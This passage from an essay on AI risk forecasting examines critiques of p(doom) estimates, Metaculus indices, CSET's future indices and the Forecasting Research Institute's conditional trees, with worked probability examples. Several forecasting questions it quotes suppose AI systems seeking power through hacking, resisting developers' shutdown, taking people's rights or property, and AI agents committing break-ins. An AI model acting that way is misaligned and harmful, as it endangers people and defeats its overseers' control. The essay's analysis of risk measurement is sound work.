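People who state a p(doom) accept the burden that the clocks' makers decline, and some critics think they should decline it too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They see only three ways forecasters could persuade a sceptic. Forecasters could point to similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing sufficiently like AI extinction has happened. They could reason from a trusted model, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of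 huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such model of technology and politics exists. Or they could ask the sceptic to trust their track record, which runs into the problem of rare events.

The rest of their argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the release of open AI models, owes them reasons they could accept. "An expert feels that it's 10%" is not such a reason, because reasonable people can reject it. They think governments could use forecasts of nearer, better-defined things, such as performance on realistic work tasks or military spending on AI, and should choose policies that do some good even if the extinction risk is negligible.

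They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. A weaker argument of theirs is that an unsure forecaster does best to state the higher end of the range, because the logarithmic score punishes a zero infinitely if the event happens. A proper scoring rule gives no such incentive. As they acknowledge in a footnote to their essay, someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% expects the best score from stating the average, 2.55%. That is well above the geometric mean of about 0.7%, so it can look like exaggeration, but it is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

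In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably produce a very low estimate of extinction risk, but that this estimate would apply to today's systems, not the future ones that people fear. The lack of data therefore undermines a confident estimate of 0.01% as much as a confident estimate of 10%.

Some replies deny that there is a special problem. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and so can apply to a unique event. This mostly fails to answer their argument, because they accept that unique events can have probabilities but object that these particular ones have too little support to justify coercion.

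Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) observe in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that beliefs about uncertain events already underlie policies such as cutting nuclear stockpiles or making a trade deal. Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If p is the chance of the disaster without the rule, the rule saves p × $5 trillion on average, so it is worth its cost if p is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if p were lower than that, even if it declines to give a number, and leaving the number unstated prevents others from challenging it.

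This shows how accurate the stated numbers need to be, though it doesn't make them any more accurate. If every serious estimate lay between 1% and 20%, the government could adopt the rule without settling the argument. If the estimates ran from 0.001% to 10%, the government could not decide from them alone, and would do better to look for a cheaper rule or one with other benefits, much as Narayanan and Kapoor advise. However, they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and nobody can score that forecast either.

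Critics of p(doom) usually have a rough figure of their own. GZERO Media told its readers in September 2026 to keep saving for retirement despite the warnings of doom. This is good advice whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or Hubinger's 10%, since a 90% chance of growing old is reason enough to save. So the advice is weak support for the article's claim that the warnings are exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor are more specific. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism about technology, they remarked that it was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. That implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

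## Indices built from questions that can be scored

Nobody can score an estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 for decades, if ever, but many smaller questions about AI will have answers by 2030. Some forecasters build indices from these smaller questions. They choose ones with deadlines and fixed resolution criteria, collect a probability for each, and publish a weighted combination. The index changes whenever the forecasts do, and when a question resolves, its answer replaces the forecast.

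### Metaculus's AGI Readiness Index

*Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) introduced this design on the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's first index concerns how ready the world will be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in 2030. Readiness is too vague to forecast directly, so Metaculus held a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Metaculus asked participants to assume that AGI arrives in 2030 and to name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before its arrival.

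The participants criticised and defended one another's questions. They preferred questions whose answers they could not already guess and that overlapped as little as possible. Each participant then distributed ten points, and eight questions scored highest. Two tied for first place, one about legislation requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, undergo outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents. According to Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, the site was also finalising a question on whether a global treaty for sharing the benefits of AI would exist before 2 January 2030. Such a treaty might make AI fairer without making it safer, so the choice of questions reflects a view of what readiness means.

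The size of a question's weight shows how informative the index's makers think it is compared with the others. The sign shows whether a "yes" should raise or lower the index. The index runs from −100 to 100 and is the weighted average of its questions. Hickman doesn't explain how a probability becomes a score on that scale, but the simplest way is to count 0% as −100, 50% as 0 and 100% as 100:

index = 100 × [w₁(2p₁ − 1) + … + wₙ(2pₙ − 1)] ÷ (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

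Each w is a weight and each p a probability. This table applies the formula to three invented questions.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Weight | Probability | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requires outside audits of AI companies | +3 | 40% | −10.0 |
| A public list of AI incidents exists | +2 | 70% | +13.3 |
| Someone steals a leading AI model | −1 | 30% | +6.7 |
| Index | | | 10.0 |

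If forecasters raised the chance of the audit law from 40% to 60%, its contribution would go from −10 to +10 and the index would rise to 30. Readers could trace the whole move to one question, which they cannot do for IMD's two-minute move in March 2026. Metaculus shows each question and its weight, the index's current value and its change that week.

If the probabilities are right, today's reading equals the expected final reading, because the formula is a weighted sum. Future rises and falls should therefore cancel out on average, since forecasters who expect a rise should already have raised their probabilities. A long run of moves in one direction, like the AI Safety Clock's, would suggest that the forecasters react too slowly.

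The level of the index means less than its changes, because the level depends on which questions the makers chose. If they had asked about an audit law by 2028 instead of 2030, the probability and the index would both have been lower, even with the world unchanged. So a reading of 10 in the example doesn't show that the world is slightly more ready than unready.

The workshop's prompt assumed that AGI arrives in 2030, but the treaty question asks whether a treaty will exist by then, with or without AGI. Governments that could see AGI coming might sign treaties they would otherwise ignore, so the chance of a treaty in the scenario the index covers could be much higher than the forecast. Metaculus could fix this by asking for the chance of a treaty if AGI arrives in 2030.

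### Who picks the questions

By July 2026 Metaculus listed three indices: the readiness index, one with 21 questions on how quickly society will adopt AI, and one with 40 questions on threats to democracy in the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* examines the last of these and finds an advantage in using forecasts. A checklist of past events would show no change until someone cancelled an election, whereas forecasters can raise their estimate of the chance of a cancelled election from 10% to 50% while there is still time to react. The expected level of threat for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%.

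The newsletter expresses more doubt about how the questions were chosen. Bright Line Watch, a group that describes itself as nonpartisan, selects them. A question about bribery gives the example of buying an official's cryptocurrency, a practice so far associated only with Republicans. A sceptic can't tell whether the group included the example because it matters or because they looked harder for one party's misconduct. An AI index would have the same problem if its questions covered dangers from open models but not the danger of a few companies gaining too much power.

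The problem is worse when an index's makers extend it into the past. Metaculus calculated readings for 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 by checking how many of the events in its 2025 questions had already happened. But questions written in 2025 reflect that year's worries, so earlier years tend to look calmer than they were.

Astral Codex Ten expects the bias to fade if the questions stay the same, because nobody in 2025 could have tailored them to the controversies of 2035. That is less reassuring for AI, because adding a question after a surprise such as the attack on Hugging Face would create a new opportunity for bias.

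Forecasters can score every probability in such an index, for example with the Brier score, but not the weights. The makers use the same weights to calculate the final reading once all the questions have resolved, so comparing an earlier reading with the final one tests only the forecasts. If the readiness index ended at 80 and AGI then went badly, the workshop might have picked the wrong questions, or a well-prepared world might have been unlucky. Hickman accepts that weights can be "vibes-based" and hopes that people will argue about them.

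### CSET's future indices

Four years before Metaculus's workshop, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a more elaborate version. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explored what technology and security would look like in 2025 by considering whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would boom or decline, which gave four combinations. After consulting experts, they dropped the combination of falling tensions and a declining industry as unlikely, and wrote scenarios for the other three.

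They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and chose measurable quantities for each predictor. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had signed up to forecast on CSET's site, Foretell. Page and colleagues compared the crowd's forecast for each quantity with a projection from past data:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ size of the projection's 95% confidence interval

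For 2021 the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the trend projection. Dividing that shortfall by the confidence interval of $156 billion gives a departure from trend of 0.9, in the direction of rising tensions. The departures for the other measures of tension were 1.1 for visas for Chinese workers, 0.5 for American opinion of China and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. With equal weights, the average is 0.6. Page and colleagues showed that it would be 0.8 if trade counted for half and the incursions for a tenth.

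They chose not to combine the predictors into a total for each scenario, because a total would magnify errors in choosing and weighting them. Their own figures show how serious that could be. In this table, a plus means the scenario predicts a rise, and a minus means it predicts a fall or, in some cases, no change. The last two rows are recalculated from the published departures.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Tensions and AI boom | Tensions and AI decline | Calm and AI boom |
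|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | + | + | − |
| Pentagon investment in AI research | 0.2 | + | + | − |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | + | − | + |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | Not used | − | + |
| Remote work in technology | 5.2 | Not used | − | + |
| Mean | | 0.33 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| Median | | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were nearly tied and that the calm one was becoming less likely. The medians support this, but the means rank the calm scenario first because job postings for remote software engineers had soared during the pandemic and outweighed everything else. Anyone who published only the mean would have told policymakers to prepare for the scenario that most of the evidence counted against.

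CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* looked at the first 16 of these quantities whose results became known. It reported only that crowd forecasting "might be" an effective way to spot departures from a trend. In January 2022 Foretell became part of a larger forecasting programme for the US government.

CSET learned more about weights in a follow-up trial. It interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a stake in the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and divided them into those who expected it to improve and those who didn't. The two groups made significantly different forecasts of public confidence in the military, the revenue of large technology companies, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. A crowd of nearly 400 forecasters agreed with the less optimistic group on all three.

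The groups also disagreed about whether a stronger American technology sector would help the relationship. Nearly half of the optimists thought it would, and none of the others did. In an index, they would be disagreeing about the sign of a weight. A crowd forecast of the sector's strength can't settle this, because the two groups could accept the same forecast and draw different conclusions.

### Key risk indicators

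In May 2025 the superforecaster Malcolm Murray proposed an index based on "key risk indicators" for transformational AI. The term comes from corporate risk management, where it means a measurement that gives early warning of trouble, as a rise in failed payments can at a bank. A few days earlier, Murray had argued in his newsletter, *Minimizing Uncertainty*, that managers of AI risk could learn a lot from cybersecurity, finance and environmental protection.

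An indicator of this kind measures the present, so its makers need data but not forecasters. To make it scorable, they would have to turn it into a question, such as whether companies will report more than 20 break-ins by AI agents in 2027. They would also have to give it a weight.

### Deriving a weight from probabilities

Experts can avoid choosing weights directly if they state how likely a catastrophe is with and without an event. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if an event C happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't, and forecasters give C a 30% chance. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is:

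P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)
= 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%
= 4.4%

If the chance of C rises to 60%, the total becomes 6.8%. Every ten-point rise in the chance of C adds 0.8 points to the total, because the two conditional estimates are eight points apart. That gap is the indicator's weight, so an expert who disputes the weight has to dispute one of the two estimates, and can't just appeal to how important C feels.

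The result makes the index a forecast instead of a rating. The calculation also reveals inconsistencies. If the same expert had separately put the overall chance at 3%, at least one of the four numbers would have to change.

With several events the weights depend on one another. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% if neither of two events happens, 3% if exactly one does and 20% if both do, and that neither event affects the chance of the other. If the second event has a 10% chance, the first adds this much to the risk:

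0.9 × (3 − 1) + 0.1 × (20 − 3) = 3.5 percentage points

If the second event has a 50% chance, the first adds 9.5 points. This would suit IMD's view that the danger comes from a combination of abilities, which a weighted mean cannot represent. But the work grows quickly with the number of questions. Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 combinations of answers, and an expert would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe for each one.

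### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to find which events matter most to estimates of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events, each at least 10% likely, would change that estimate most. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events in order, with the chance of the final outcome revised at each step.

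The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of extinction if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer, and reported it as the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove.

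One way to calculate such a share is to use the Brier score, although other measures of uncertainty give different figures. In the example with event C, the 4.4% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0421. Once forecasters know whether C has happened, the expected score falls to 0.0407, so the answer removes about 3.2% of the uncertainty. If C had only a 1% chance of happening, the answer would remove about 0.3%, even though the gap between the conditional estimates would still be eight percentage points.

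The value of information therefore helps an index's makers choose which questions to ask, but it is a poor guide to how much each should count, because it already takes the event's probability into account. An index that gave C a small weight because C was unlikely would react too little if C became likely.

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. These were the top five from each source:

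| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take basic rights or property from many people | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
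| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the others. The low figure for intelligence parity supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the question defined parity too weakly to matter for policy. Even the answer to the most informative question would leave more than 93% of the uncertainty unresolved.

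The interview questions have detailed criteria. The one about rights and property resolves as "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The shutdown question resolves as "yes" only if an AI that cost more than $5 million seeks power, for instance by hacking, and its developers then try to disable or destroy it. These criteria leave less room for argument than IMD's thresholds, but they still leave some. For example, the attack on Hugging Face might count only if stopping a group of agents amounts to disabling the model they run on.

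The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts gave more importance to advanced abilities and to whether AI systems had the right goals. McCaslin and colleagues treat this as weak evidence. Only eight superforecasters rated the questions, some of the forecasts took a minute or less, and most of the experts were already worried about AI.

The researchers also did not require an event to cause the outcome. Revenue from deep learning may be informative because it shows how fast AI is advancing, in which case taxing the revenue might do little to reduce the risk. The same is true of the workshop's public list of incidents. Careful governments might be more likely to create such a list, but a careless government would not become careful by publishing one to improve its reading on the index.

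### Scoring the conditional estimates

Deriving a weight makes it explicit but not necessarily easy to check. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* describes a format in which forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome both if an event happens and if it doesn't. Its example concerns how the market share of the search engine Bing bears on the decline of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Only one of the two conditions comes true, so nobody can score the other estimate.

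Only one of the two estimates behind each weight can ever be scored, which is a serious problem because the weight is the difference between them. Suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% if event C happens and 2% if it doesn't. If C happens and humanity is still here in 2100, the 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, but the 2% can never be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute has put some of its extinction questions on Metaculus as conditional pairs, in a series called *Conditional Trees* (2024) that closes on 1 July 2100.

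McCaslin and colleagues suggest an earlier test, which is to follow up from 2030, when the first questions resolve, and see whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. If a forecaster had said they would go from 4% to 10% after an event but stayed at 4%, the stated weight would have misdescribed their thinking. Moving to 10% would show only that the forecaster was consistent.

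Researchers could also replace extinction with an outcome they can observe. For example, they could ask forecasters for the chance of a major AI-assisted theft in each of 50 countries, with and without a new security law. Some countries would pass the law and others wouldn't, so researchers could score both kinds of estimate. Good scores would show that the forecasters can judge how one event changes the chance of another, though perhaps not for catastrophes.

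### Indicators without a total

The alternative is to publish a dashboard of the kind Ravallion favoured, with the forecasts side by side and no total. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) does this when it discusses individual measures of AI progress. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, forecasters had expected AI systems to close most of the gap with the best human performance during 2025. By May the model o4-mini had passed the median human expert when given 32 hours. *AI 2025 Forecasts* warns that this result covers only five of the seven tasks and that the score was read off a graph. Such a warning would probably be lost if the score were one of 20 inputs to a total.

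A list of forecasts is also easier to agree on. Two people who will never agree on p(doom) can agree to forecast whether an event will happen by 2030, and the outcome will help show which of them, if either, was better informed. CSET's trial worked this way, as did the institute's study of the worried and sceptical groups. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests going further by taking another person's breakdown of a problem and putting in your own probabilities.

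Readers who want a total can then calculate their own. Suppose forecasters give event C a 30% chance. A worried reader who thinks C would raise the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 10% gets a total risk of 4.4%, and a sceptical reader who thinks C would raise it from 0.5% to 1% gets 0.65%. If the chance of C rises to 60%, the worried reader's total goes up by 2.4 percentage points and the sceptic's by 0.15. A published average of the two totals would rise by about 1.3 points, which is about half the worried reader's increase and more than eight times the sceptic's.
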